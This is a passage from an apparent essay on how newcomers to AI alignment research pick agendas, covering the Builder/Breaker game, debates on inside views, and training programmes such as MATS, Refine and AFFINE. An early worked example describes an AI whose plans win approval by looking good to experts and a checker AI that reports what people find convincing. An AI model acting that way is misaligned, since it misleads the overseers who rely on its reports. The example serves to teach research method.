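He advises newcomers to start with complete proposals for a safe and useful AGI and look for the fundamental reason each would fail, rather than join an agenda or compare several and choose one. He calls this the Builder/Breaker game, and says newcomers should play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent one or two of their own and break those, along with some more from the literature.

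He prefers whole proposals to components because people who only work on components don't learn about "shell games", in which the hardest part of a proposal stays hidden because each component relies on another to deal with it. The term comes from a fairground game in which the operator hides a pea under one of several cups and moves the cups around.

In one possible round of the game, Ines plays the Builder and a friend plays the Breaker. Ines proposes training a powerful AI that only answers questions. She would ask it how to cure a disease, and experts would have to approve its plan before anyone acted on it. Her friend objects that the experts may not be able to understand the plan, and that training the AI on their approval rewards plans that look good to them.

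Ines adds a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's plans. Her friend points out that the second AI also learned from human approval, so it may report whatever people find convincing. Ines then suggests using interpretability to check whether the second AI is being honest. Her friend replies that she would have to learn what honesty looks like inside a network from cases where people already know the truth, and nothing guarantees that the pattern will hold in cases where they don't know it.

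Every patch left Ines with the same problem of getting reliable feedback on answers that nobody can check. She relied first on the experts to solve it, then on the second AI, then on the interpretability tool. Someone who worked only on the second AI could have made steady progress for years while assuming that the tool would ensure honesty.

Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to draw broad conclusions from such failures, even though broad claims are more likely to be wrong. Ines might claim that no proposal can work without reliable feedback on answers that nobody can check. Her friend looks for a counterexample and suggests asking the AI only for things that people can check easily, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Ines answers that a proof can't establish that a drug is safe for patients. His proposal is a counterexample to her claim in mathematics but not in medicine,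 so she has learned something about which uses of AI are hard to make safe.

They could do all this in an afternoon without writing any code. Ines would have found an assumption that matters to both interpretability and oversight, much as the commenter under Ngo's 2023 post found one that matters to debate.

But her friend's objections are only arguments, and it would take experiments to find out whether a pattern for honesty carries over to difficult questions. Two beginners might accept a bad objection and drop a good idea. Many rounds of the game could also discourage people in the way Perez described. Benson-Tilsen accepts some of that risk because he thinks people who can't seriously doubt their own ideas won't contribute to the hard parts of the problem.

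### How little to defer and how little to read

Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers to assume that they already defer to other people on many important questions. He considers this normal and necessary, but wants them to find out where they defer and gradually investigate those questions themselves. He worries most about background assumptions that determine what a person works on. People can go years without examining these, and by then they have built a research career on them.

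Newcomers often ask what "alignment" means, or whose values an AI should have. He agrees that these questions are important and lack satisfactory answers, but thinks people often raise them to avoid learning what someone else has already worked out.

His reading list is much shorter than Wentworth's. He suggests the less mathematical writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, and little else. He argues that the field has neither solved nor stated its important problems, so newcomers can't find them by reading. If he is right, a careful survey of existing agendas might mostly teach people which problems the field has chosen to work on instead.

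This list is in some tension with his advice on deference. Someone who reads Yudkowsky and little else will learn one person's account of why alignment is hard before they can judge it. They may also spend months reinventing existing work, which Wentworth's skimming is meant to prevent. Trying to break proposals from the literature reduces both risks, as long as newcomers choose proposals from people who disagree with Yudkowsky.

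Benson-Tilsen's advice to mentors also differs from that of Perez, who recommends working with someone who has a strong view of the field. Benson-Tilsen wants mentors to give very motivated students firm advice about how to think while leaving the content to them. He compares this to a climbing coach who tells a student to vary their attempts more but doesn't tell them where to put their foot. He thinks mentors generally shouldn't tell students to trust a particular person on a key question, because the students will learn that they should trust somebody.

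He acknowledges that following his advice tends to make it harder to find funding, mentors and collaborators, because the problems he considers most important are hard to explain to outsiders. He suggests also doing some work that is easier to explain and keeping open the option to leave. If people decide the drawbacks are too great, he would rather they admit it than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the core of the problem.

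*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* contains no evidence that its method works, as Benson-Tilsen says at the start. In the comments, he called most current alignment research barely alignment research at all, though he thought some of it helped make the risks clear to other people. He wasn't much more hopeful about agent foundations, and compared most of it to ancient Greek mathematicians doing work that would help people reach the moon a very long time later. He suspected that a faster approach existed but didn't know what it was, and called his position "basically just a guess about methodology".

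According to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, Rapoport took part in the summer 2024 programme under Benson-Tilsen after a PhD in mathematics and a postdoctoral position. He used computational tests and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, to develop the theory of natural latents, which comes from Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. So he brought specialist knowledge to the field, as Wentworth recommends, but he applied it to one part of an existing agenda. He may also have played many rounds of Builder/Breaker, but because he had already done a postdoc, his case is a poor guide to how the method would work for a recent graduate.

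### Nanda and Shah on inside views

The advisers who want newcomers to think for themselves assume that an inside view is worth the time it takes to develop. Nanda questioned this in a 2022 post of exercises for developing an inside view. He thought people often wildly overrated inside views, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the field's researchers live, and he knew people who did great work without one. He also thought people developed inside views naturally while trying to contribute, rather than by locking themselves in a room for months to meditate on safety.

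Rohin Shah replied that he had more or less done that. He spent months reading papers and blog posts, thinking about them, and talking to other junior graduate students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI who were also trying to understand the problem. He did some research during that time, but considered it mostly irrelevant to how his views developed.

Shah also disagreed with Nanda about what an inside view is for. Nanda had treated it mainly as a way to reach true beliefs, and experts' beliefs are probably more accurate than a beginner's. Shah thought its main purpose was to improve research by guiding the many small decisions researchers make.

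Shah explained this with an example from his own earlier advice. Bob, a newcomer, asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. She considers everything she knows about the risks and possible solutions, and answers "robustness", which roughly means making neural networks behave reliably in unusual conditions. Bob doesn't know what she had in mind, so he will probably improve robustness in some way that doesn't help. Shah gives him a 1% chance of making valuable progress. If Bob has instead thought for himself and prefers impact regularisation, which means discouraging an AI from causing large side effects, Shah gives him a 50% chance, because Bob understands what he is trying to achieve.

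If *R* is the value of progress on robustness and *I* is the value of progress on impact regularisation, Bob should follow his own view when

0.5 × *I* > 0.01 × *R*.

He should therefore do so unless robustness is more than 50 times as valuable. This holds even if Alice is more likely than Bob to be right about which problem matters more.

The result depends on how badly Bob misunderstands Alice. If she spends a day explaining her reasons and raises his chance of success to 10%, he should choose robustness whenever it is more than five times as valuable. Shah added that Bob could also carry out Alice's agenda with her as his mentor, which would probably be more directly useful than either project. His example is therefore an argument against working alone on a topic taken from an expert, but not against joining the expert's team. Nanda's model of ten researchers gave a more favourable result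 for deference, partly because its newcomer adopts one researcher's whole view, while Bob takes only a single word from Alice.

Nanda broadly agreed with the criticism. He accepted that anyone who wants to lead alignment research needs an inside view, whether or not it makes their beliefs more accurate, and that he had undersold this. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, who often felt pressure to have a complete view of their own. Shah hadn't realised this, and thought those people only needed to understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions.

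Shah conceded that nobody could work everything out from first principles, and said he relied on other people for some of the data behind his views. He also thought it was reasonable to defer to others in choosing an area and then develop an inside view of that area only.

They still differed on timing. Nanda thought new researchers could develop their views on the job or after starting a PhD, while doing research under a mentor. Shah agreed that experience in one area gives people a view of that area, but he thought an overall view of the risk from AI had to come from thinking about it, because nobody can run experiments on AGI.

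Their own histories don't settle this. Nanda found long periods of solitary thinking difficult and exhausting, and said that Shah's experience suggested his advice might not generalise well. Shah was doing a PhD while he was thinking, so he had supervisors and fellow students, which a graduate trying the same thing alone at home would not have. He says he learned how to do research from practice and from his advisers. Nanda also worried about people's wellbeing. When Shah asked how many people who tried to form inside views approached it in an unhealthy way, Nanda guessed about 40%, but warned that the people he had heard from were a biased sample.

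Nanda's exercises are an easier way to begin. One is to set a timer for five minutes, take a large claim such as "it is valuable to reduce the risk from AGI", and break it into smaller and smaller claims. People can then see where they are relying on someone else. Shah thought this was a good way to measure an inside view but was less sure it was good for building one, because a beginner's first breakdown will be bad and will change. Even he and another experienced researcher broke down the case for AI safety differently.

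Another commenter thought the right amount of reading depended on the job. Someone who advises a government should know what the leading researchers believe and why. A researcher whose job is to produce new ideas probably shouldn't start with that, because new ideas tend to come from knowing an unusual combination of things, which is less likely if you read what everyone else reads. This supports Benson-Tilsen's short reading list for people like him, but not for most newcomers, who will spend their first years carrying out other people's ideas.

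### Ngo's fellows who were chosen to think

In 2023 Ngo told newcomers to treat abstract work as useless until it led to code or theorems. In late 2025 a MATS mentor, apparently Ngo, put a much higher value on time spent thinking. The mentor was commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, in a thread where Kidd and Oliver Habryka argued about the quality of the programme's participants.

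Ngo wrote that he wanted people who were trying to understand very deeply how intelligence works. At the latest MATS programme's poster session, he found that a large majority of the projects seemed shallow. He acknowledged that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months, but said few of the projects seemed even to be heading towards it. He named one participant as an exception, though he thought that person's core assumptions were wrong. He only looked at the posters quickly, so his judgement is better evidence of what he values than of the projects' quality.

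Ngo contrasted them with his own 2017 internship under Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Evans, 2020, *Curriculum Vitae*). He spent the three months basically sitting around and thinking about AI safety. He wrote some blog posts, but nothing that an employer could easily assess. He believes the internship helped push him towards thinking more deeply later, though he says it is hard to know how much.

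That is a different standard from Ngo's 2023 advice. A reviewer who looked at what he had produced by the end of the internship might have concluded that he had wasted it. If its main benefit was to change how he thought over the following years, the reviewer could not have seen that after three months, or told Ngo apart from an intern who spent the three months thinking and got nothing from it.

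Ngo thought that incentives discouraged this kind of work even when mentors wanted it, because participants' careers benefit most from projects that others can easily understand and evaluate. So for his next group he selected people who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without feeling much pressure to produce something, adding "We'll see how that goes". Someone else in the thread, who had no PhD or coding skills, said they had struggled to find a mentor who offered room for this, since most seemed to want someone to test a very specific hypothesis.

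The group was probably part of the ninth MATS programme, which ran from January to March 2026, according to beyarkay's *MATS 9 Retrospective & Advice*. There is little public evidence of how it went. MATS's page on his part of the programme, *Richard Ngo*, lists three recent projects but doesn't say which group did them. One treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. Another describes the circuits inside neural networks using models of how evolution acts on several levels at once. The third extends results on "Löbian" cooperation to cases that involve probabilities. In this kind of cooperation, computer programs cooperate because each can prove things about what the other will do.

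*Selection As Noisy Channel*, which a fellow wrote under Ngo, definitely came from that programme. It treats natural selection as a process that passes information from an environment to a population. Selection must supply −ln *p* units of information for a new gene variant to spread from a starting frequency *p* to the whole population. A variant that starts at one in a thousand needs about 6.9 units, or 10 bits. The fellow describes the post as teaching material that brings together known results, and intended to refer to it in later work. A follow-up under Ngo used similar ideas to explain how competing genes can come to form a single organism, but left the connection to neural networks for later posts.

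At least one of the fellows produced careful written work that included mathematics, and later built on it. The work's value for alignment depends on whether the connection to neural networks proves useful. Nobody has compared Ngo's fellows with similar people who spent the same months running experiments, and judging by his own internship, that comparison would have to wait several years.

Ngo's fellows weren't entirely free to form their own picture of the problem, either. They could work on anything interesting as long as they aimed for a clear conceptual understanding of it, but Ngo offered better mentoring on topics close to his own research. According to another MATS description of his group, fellows would help him build a theory of "coalitional agency", and the work will mainly suit people with strong mathematical backgrounds who have read some of his writing on the subject and found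 it interesting. Someone who joined on those terms would spend three months thinking about a problem Ngo had chosen, and would still need to ask why solving it would make AI safer.

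## What training programmes require of newcomers

Few newcomers get as much freedom as Ngo gave his fellows. Training programmes have a limited number of places and mentors, so organisers must decide how much people should know before they start, who should choose their problem, and how soon they should justify it. MATS has trained more than 600 researchers since late 2021, and most of its participants settle on a project with a mentor within the first few weeks.

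### MATS's rules in 2023

Ryan Kidd, now co-director of MATS, explained the programme's rules in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, a 2023 reply to people who thought programmes like his were growing the field too fast. One of their worries was that newcomers would defer to their mentors and never examine important assumptions.

MATS required participants to know about as much as the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals taught, which took roughly one working week in total. They then joined a "stream" of one or more mentors with a shared agenda. A month into the in-person phase, they had to submit a research plan that described a threat model (a particular way AI could cause a catastrophe), gave the project's theory of change, and listed the planned outputs with deadlines.

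The in-person phase lasted about two months, so participants wrote the plan halfway through. Wentworth would probably object that arguments people collect after choosing a strategy can't improve the choice. But someone who couldn't write a convincing plan still had a month to change the project. Perez also writes his justifications after the first experiments.

MATS told participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn a mentor's way of thinking well enough to use it without assuming it is right. MATS encouraged them to treat the project as their own, and several switched mentors when their interests diverged. People in the same stream generally shared an office, so MATS tried to separate them in its housing and in the discussion groups for a more advanced course. It also invited seminar speakers with opposing views. Participants could go to support staff with problems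 they didn't want to raise with a mentor.

MATS was also developing lessons on research breadth (reading the literature and noticing gaps), depth (testing hypotheses and finishing projects), and what it called epistemology, which included the Builder/Breaker method. So MATS intended to teach some of what Benson-Tilsen recommends, but alongside a mentor's project rather than before one.

### Kidd's two failure modes

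One commenter thought the critics' worries conflicted with each other. If the field has too many naive opinions, the commenter argued, this may be because newcomers learn from equally inexperienced friends instead of from experts. The commenter wanted newcomers to start by deferring to experienced people and more mentors who were willing to teach.

Kidd replied that if nobody absorbs the experts' models of the problem, the field fills up with naive and overconfident opinions, and novices keep making the same basic mistakes. MATS tried to prevent this by selecting people who could absorb a mentor's models, and it generally didn't accept anyone without a mentor. But Kidd also said that the field gets stuck in its existing approaches if everybody absorbs those models and defers to them. To prevent that, MATS used the research plan and the mixed discussion groups to make participants examine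 their assumptions and defend them to people from other streams.

Suppose Ines joins a stream on debate. On the first day, her mentor can tell her that nothing guarantees the AI debaters will try to win by the rules, a problem she might have taken weeks to notice alone. A housemate who works on agent foundations then asks why anyone should expect debate to work on systems much more capable than people. If Ines has only learned to repeat her mentor's answer, she will probably struggle with the housemate's next question.

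But her housemate is also a beginner and may know too little about debate to ask a good question. Mixed groups can show Ines that her mentor's assumptions are controversial, but are less likely to show her who is right.

### How the rules have changed

MATS has relaxed its requirement that participants take a course first. *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) expected accepted participants who hadn't taken one to finish it before the training phase. By January 2026, *Applying to MATS* (2026) listed equivalent knowledge among the ideal applicant's qualifications and encouraged people who didn't meet every criterion to apply. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says prior experience in AI safety isn't required. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because people can take a course without having any experience, and MATS also tells applicants that they should already be familiar with models of AI risk.

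Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview from around the start of 2026, that MATS's selection doesn't put much emphasis on breadth of knowledge, mostly because mentors don't necessarily want it. He thought this was "maybe a weakness" if MATS didn't then help people build that breadth. He still recommended an introductory course to everyone, because people who skip it may discover mid-project that they don't know where the gaps in the field are or how their work fits in. The discussion groups, one of the main defences against deference in 2023, now happened only occasionally. Seminars continued, and he thought contact between streams still broadened people's knowledge quickly.

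Fellows, as MATS now calls participants, still submit a research plan midway through the programme, though MATS describes this only as something they "traditionally" do. In 2025, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, admission to the extension depended largely on the mentor's endorsement and an anonymous review of the plan. This gave participants a reason to take the theory of change seriously, but also to make it sound convincing and keep their mentor happy, neither of which helps anyone who is starting to doubt the mentor's agenda.

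The extension has grown from four months in 2023 to between six and twelve. About three-quarters of fellows continue into it rather than leave after the first three months, and *Applying to MATS* estimates that it makes up around 60% of the time people spend in the programme. A fellow who takes the full twelve-month extension spends about 15 months at MATS, often on research that began as a project chosen in the first few weeks.

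### Who picks the problem at MATS

An applicant's agenda is mostly decided before the programme begins. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical or theoretical research. Those who advance can then apply to as many streams as they like within those tracks, and MATS asks them to rank their choices. But it accepts only about 4–7% of applicants, so few can count on getting their favourite. If Ines ranks scalable oversight first and interpretability third, and only the interpretability mentor wants her, her agenda will depend more on how that mentor rates her than on her own view of the field.

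Within a stream, her freedom depends on the mentor. The descriptions in *Autumn 2026* vary a lot:

- In a stream on tests of defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow.
- At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on theory, the mentor and fellow discuss possible projects and choose one that suits the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows there work on several projects.
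- A biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to define a project, subject to his or her agreement, and lets them explore several during the first week.
- Mentors at Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit their preferences.

The Anthropic arrangement resembles Perez's habit of running quick experiments before committing to an idea. A week is long enough to discover that a dataset is unusable or that two people work badly together. The stream covers both oversight and interpretability, but a beginner probably can't judge in a week which matters more.

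Before newcomers make any of these choices, MATS decides which mentors to offer them. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates the people who apply to be mentors. MATS then adds some mentors for diversity because Kidd thinks the committee may be biased. He compared MATS to an index fund, which buys a little of everything instead of betting on one view.

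In late 2025, a critic in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* claimed that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment. Kidd answered that the complaint concerned two mentors, whose research he considered important. He said the decision was difficult and was informed by the committee and by feedback from past participants. The critic called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered, but he thought it deferred too much and didn't think its organisers should leave research priorities to a committee. If he is right, participants who question their own mentor may still never meet one with the agenda they should have joined.

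### Kidd and Habryka on learning strategy later

The same thread contains a longer argument between Kidd and, apparently, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Habryka thought the quality of MATS participants had been falling for several programmes. He claimed that by the end of a recent one, half of them couldn't really say why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

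Kidd disputed this, pointing out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3% in summer 2025, and that coding scores and mentors' ratings had also risen. Habryka replied that his theory predicted a falling acceptance rate, because as a programme becomes a way into well-paid jobs, it attracts more people who are good at seeming to be what selectors want. He also suspected that ratings had gone up because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill.

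These figures support Kidd's claim that participants have become better at machine learning, but they don't measure whether participants understand the problem. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes said that most people in the later one were very concerned about the risk, but a few seemed never to have thought much about it. This person remembered some participants in each programme as impressive and some as very incompetent, with more of both in the earlier one. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests Habryka's "half" was too high.

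Kidd agreed with part of Habryka's description. He thought the average participant now spent much more time on experiments, relative to reading about strategy, than three years earlier, and he approved. MATS had tried strategy workshops and reading groups many times, but fewer people engaged with them than with the seminars. Its mentors increasingly cared mainly about whether someone could carry out research, which he considered "a feature, not a bug". He added that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to think people could learn strategy and research taste on the job.

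Habryka accepted that people can often learn these things on the job. But he argued that large organisations hire mostly people who will carry out existing plans, and so put a lot of pressure on any programme that supplies their staff. The field may still lack people who can decide what those plans should be. He also thought that many mentors who do good research don't know what matters most for the field. If so, their preferences about assistants don't show what a newcomer will need to know in five years.

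Kidd's claim would be more reassuring if MATS could show that its participants learn strategy later. A fellow with ten weeks to produce results, in a programme where strategy workshops attract little interest, has few reasons to spend time on strategy. One commenter suspected that competition for extension funding kept people away from the workshops. Kidd doubted the pressure was that strong, since 75% of the latest group had got an extension. But participants also need something to show employers, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that in many cases having done MATS won't be enough without a strong piece of work at the end.

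The two also disagreed about how many people the field needs to set research directions. Kidd thought that the share of participants who seemed likely to start new agendas had fallen, but that their number had probably grown along with the programme. He also expected mentors to value strategy more as AI takes over some of the work of running experiments.

### Refine and the attempt to produce new agendas

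Adam Shimi designed Refine for people who wanted to set their own direction from the start. He ran it in London in 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company, because he thought existing programmes mostly trained people to work under a researcher on an established agenda. He wanted participants to develop their own agendas, radically different from existing ones. He also argued for such a programme in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* because newcomers who start alone get almost no feedback, so they struggle to stay motivated or to know whether their work is relevant.

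Shimi planned to admit four or five people for three months and pay them about $3,000 a month. They would spend the first month discussing what the alignment problem is and what each existing approach assumes. They would spend the next two inventing, testing, and discarding or changing research ideas until each person had one worth another six months. They didn't have to work on Conjecture's agendas or Shimi's own ideas. They also wrote early, with the first day for publishing blog posts coming after a week of readings, discussions and exercises.

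In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five and planned no further groups. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more skills before working on alignment directly.

He blamed the way he had run the programme. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the participants were too similar, and he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. He thought he should have put more weight on selecting people who generate their own ideas and can work independently. He also wished he had begun with more exercises, a quick tour of current research, and a determined effort to find flaws in people's models of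 alignment.

The participants still learned a lot. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several established researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. Some participants had already been working in alignment when they arrived, though. All the participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise.

None of the five participants produced a radically new agenda, but this is weak evidence against the general approach. If each had a 10% chance of producing one, all five would fail about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Even with a 30% chance each, all five would fail about one time in six. The result does, however, make it unlikely that three months of this kind of training usually works. One commenter thought that the success rate would be very low even for a programme that did everything right, and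 that three months was clearly too short.

Shimi had also come to doubt his goal of training people to find new directions. He thought it could be a way of leaving the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to somebody else, and he preferred to work on that question himself. He praised MATS for training conceptual researchers and said its organisers were trying to give participants a broader picture of the field, as Refine had.

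In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd named Refine as a kind of programme the field should have more of. He didn't think good ideas were the main shortage, but argued that if they were, the field should try many things and expect most to fail. A programme that produces one important agenda from 50 people might be worth its cost to a funder, but it would look much less attractive to the other 49, who would have spent three months on ideas that didn't work out.

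### Programmes for outsiders and for thinking

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (for "principles of intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems"), tries to bring people from other disciplines into alignment. That gives it a better chance than Refine had of finding the unusual knowledge that Wentworth considers valuable. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi said PIBBSS had gathered a more diverse group than his own but still had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

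PIBBSS has also supported people who fit less well at MATS. Both mentors in the dispute over MATS's selection had received a lot of support from PIBBSS. When Habryka wrote that he could get excited about a programme devoted to ambitious work on the nature of intelligence, someone replied that this sounded like PIBBSS. Kidd mentioned Refine and PIBBSS's residency with Iliad as examples of incubators for new agendas.

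*AFFINE* describes a 2026 seminar that went further than Refine by not asking participants for an agenda at all. About thirty people spent a month together studying the hardest parts of alignment, with no required output. The organisers argue that in an unsettled field, people can only be sure of producing something presentable in a few months if they accept a framing of the problem too early. They thought this pushed some newcomers who could do foundational work towards easier and less important problems.

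At first, AFFINE's participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them that they were there to do theoretical work, and that nobody could make much progress on it in a month. The organisers also built an app in which participants could offer to explain topics to each other, instead of giving each person one mentor. Next time, they want a clearer curriculum that begins with the hard problems, and a mentor for each participant to go to for open-ended guidance. So the organisers of both Refine and AFFINE concluded that people need more help with thinking for themselves than they had provided, although AFFINE's organisers also want to schedule fewer activities.

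Participants rated AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. MATS's fellows gave their programme an average of 9.4, and everyone at Refine said they would highly recommend it. People seem to enjoy spending time with others who care about the same problem, however the programme works, so these ratings don't help much in choosing between programmes.

### Short projects before a longer commitment

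Newcomers can also try an agenda for much less than three months. Apart Research runs online hackathons every month, and MATS has recommended them to applicants. In a hackathon, people usually work in small teams to build something in a few days. If Ines entered one on a different subject each month, she could try several agendas in half a year while keeping her job. She would mostly learn which kinds of work suit her, as with Nanda's weekend projects.

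Nanda's group at MATS takes on newcomers in stages. Applicants first do a work test, which MATS describes as about 12 hours of research. Kidd summarised the instructions as "just find something interesting". For summer 2026, about 32 people then joined a five-week online exploration programme, and about eight of them were to continue to the 12-week research phase. This gave Nanda several weeks to assess candidates before offering them a full place. Candidates could use that time to find out whether they liked interpretability, but the programme didn't give them a comparison with other agendas.

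| Programme | Reading or background | Who picks the problem | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2023 | An introductory course or equivalent | The participant and a mentor, within the mentor's stream | About 2 months, with a possible 4-month extension |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Familiarity with AI risk models; no safety experience required | Varies from the mentor alone to the fellow with the mentor's approval | 10 weeks, with a possible 6–12 month extension |
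| Nanda's work test | What the chosen project needs | The applicant, within interpretability | About 12 hours |
| Refine, 2022 | First month spent on the problem and existing approaches | The participant | 3 months |
| AFFINE, 2026 | Varying familiarity with alignment | No project required | 1 month |

Even Refine, which Shimi created to produce new agendas, gave people only a month to survey the field before they started proposing ideas. None of these programmes pays a beginner to read for half a year. Organisers may think such a long survey is a bad use of time, and they would also find it hard to tell whether it was going well.

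In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a longer residency, lasting 6 to 24 months, with one track for founding new agendas or organisations. MATS wants experienced researchers with a substantial body of work, though they don't need formal publications. Ines couldn't apply yet, but one way to qualify would be to spend a few years working on other people's agendas.

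## Career histories, hiring interviews and alumni outcomes

Some alignment researchers who set their own research direction, including Wentworth and Steven Byrnes, did not begin by working on other people's agendas. Nanda did, but only after trying other kinds of work. Nanda and Wentworth each took about a year to settle on a line of research.

### Nanda's search for the right agenda

Nanda began to take AI safety seriously in his final year at university. He thought he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether the problem was real and which agenda was best, or he might take a job working on the wrong thing. This seemed impossible because so many clever people disagreed, and he almost gave up on the field. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, the slides for a talk he later gave, lists the need to find "the one true agenda" among common misconceptions.

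He had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street and knew he would enjoy the work. But he realised he could try safety research for a year or two and go back to finance if it went badly. He did three internships in a row: theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute, experiments on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah had spent his months of reading. He also asked the researchers he met how their work would reduce the risk. One at OpenAI said he had started without clear views of his own and developed them gradually at work.

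Nanda finished the year with several offers and chose to work on interpretability at Anthropic with Chris Olah, a pioneer of the subject. He wasn't sure this was the best option, but he was excited about it and expected he could leave within a few months without hard feelings. A few months in, he thought it had clearly been a great decision, although he still deferred to other people on parts of the case for interpretability.

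Nanda surveyed the field by working in three parts of it, then joined an agenda before he had a complete inside view. He could take that risk partly because he had a well-paid career to fall back on.

His history also suggests some caution about short tests of personal fit. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he hadn't massively enjoyed any of the internships, including one in interpretability, which he later "fell in love with" at Anthropic. The pandemic may have spoiled that internship, or the project may not have suited him. If several months in an area can be such a weak test of fit, Ines shouldn't rule out an agenda because of one bad weekend.

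In 2022 Nanda recommended spending perhaps 10% of one's time over the long term on high-level thinking, and more before major decisions such as choosing a career path. For someone working full-time, 10% is half a day a week.

### Wentworth and Byrnes

Wentworth never went to graduate school, though he says in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that his undergraduate courses looked a lot like a PhD programme. He went a year without a job before his first grant, which many newcomers couldn't afford to do. He suggests easing into the field by writing and getting comments, then going full-time by the time a grant arrives.

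Byrnes spent longer easing into the field. He had a job and children when he took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019. According to his comment on Wentworth's guide, he had little time and didn't know the field well, so he hoped only to make minor contributions, such as helpful comments on other people's posts. He finds it easier to study a subject when he needs the knowledge for something, so he wrote a talk introducing the field to beginners. He gave it once, then tried and failed to give it to another audience.

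His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He then had different ones and blogged about them for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund rejected him and explained what was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Someone had passed his application on, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later. In a comment on *Some advice on independent research*, he said he had worked independently because he didn't want to move to another city and few organisations would hire remote staff.

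Byrnes therefore started producing work for other people early, long before he had good answers to Hamming's questions, and committed to an agenda only later. He thought Wentworth's warning about having no picture of the main obstacles made sense for people seeking full-time funding, but that people just starting to dabble obviously wouldn't have that picture yet. Wentworth agreed, and quoted him in the guide to reassure readers who would never describe themselves as aiming for a major contribution.

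### Three fellows who dropped two projects

*How (not) to choose a research project* describes the first three weeks Garrett, Chu and Johannes spent under Wentworth in MATS's second programme. They set out to find the most important problem in alignment, much as his guide recommends.

They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew an arrow to each problem that makes it hard, then did the same for each of those problems. Many branches led to a concept that nobody could define precisely, such as agency. They decided to look for a general method of turning intuitive concepts into mathematical ones, and planned to test it on simple examples such as roundness. Wentworth said it was "the best he's heard yet", but according to a footnote, it was among the first projects he had looked at, and the others were even worse. After reading a probability textbook and talking to another researcher,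 they concluded that it was a bad project.

Next, they planned to develop a better version of information theory. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment, and they didn't have one.

Their third idea was an experiment to examine how reinforcement learning changes a language model's internal numbers, since this training seems to make the model behave more like an agent. A commenter doubted that they could separate changes in agency from changes in the model's abilities or goals, and suggested starting with much smaller models. They agreed to try the easy version first.

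The fellows no longer thought beginners should look for the single most important problem, because it is hard to identify without doing research. They recommended listing several very important problems and working on any they have a clever idea for, preferably one that gives fast feedback. The fellows had also tried the "alignment game tree" of proposals and objections that *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* recommends. It gave them little insight into what to work on, because they mostly argued about whether a particular objection applied to a particular proposal.

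They had avoided existing research while drawing their whiteboard tree so that it wouldn't limit their ideas. They later thought it best to draw one tree before reading other people's work and another after, so that the second would include the obstacles researchers had actually run into.

Their report supports Nanda's advice about feedback. But they dropped both bad projects because of a book and some conversations, before spending months on either. If they had started work on the new information theory, they might have taken much longer to notice that they couldn't say what it was for. They had only just chosen the third project when they wrote, so their report is evidence about how beginners choose projects, but not about whether the final choice was good.

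### Survivorship bias and luck

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a path only by the people who succeeded on it. Suppose 20 of 400 people who blog about alignment in their spare time eventually get funding, while 20 of 100 people who join a mentor get jobs. If everyone who succeeds writes about it, readers will find 20 success stories for each path, even though joining a mentor worked four times as often.

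The missing stories also make it hard to tell which habits mattered. Byrnes kept writing after his first ideas turned out to be bad, but some people who never had a good idea probably kept writing too. This problem affects the account by Garrett and colleagues less because they published it before they knew how things would turn out.

Nanda is wary of treating his own career as a model. When Wiblin asked how he had accomplished so much by 26, he said it was "mostly luck". He had joined interpretability when the field was tiny but attracting a lot of excitement. He thinks people who join a small, fast-growing field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. He was about the fourth person on Anthropic's interpretability team, which had more than 25 members by 2025. He later joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an individual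 researcher, but the team's lead stepped down after a few months and he took over.

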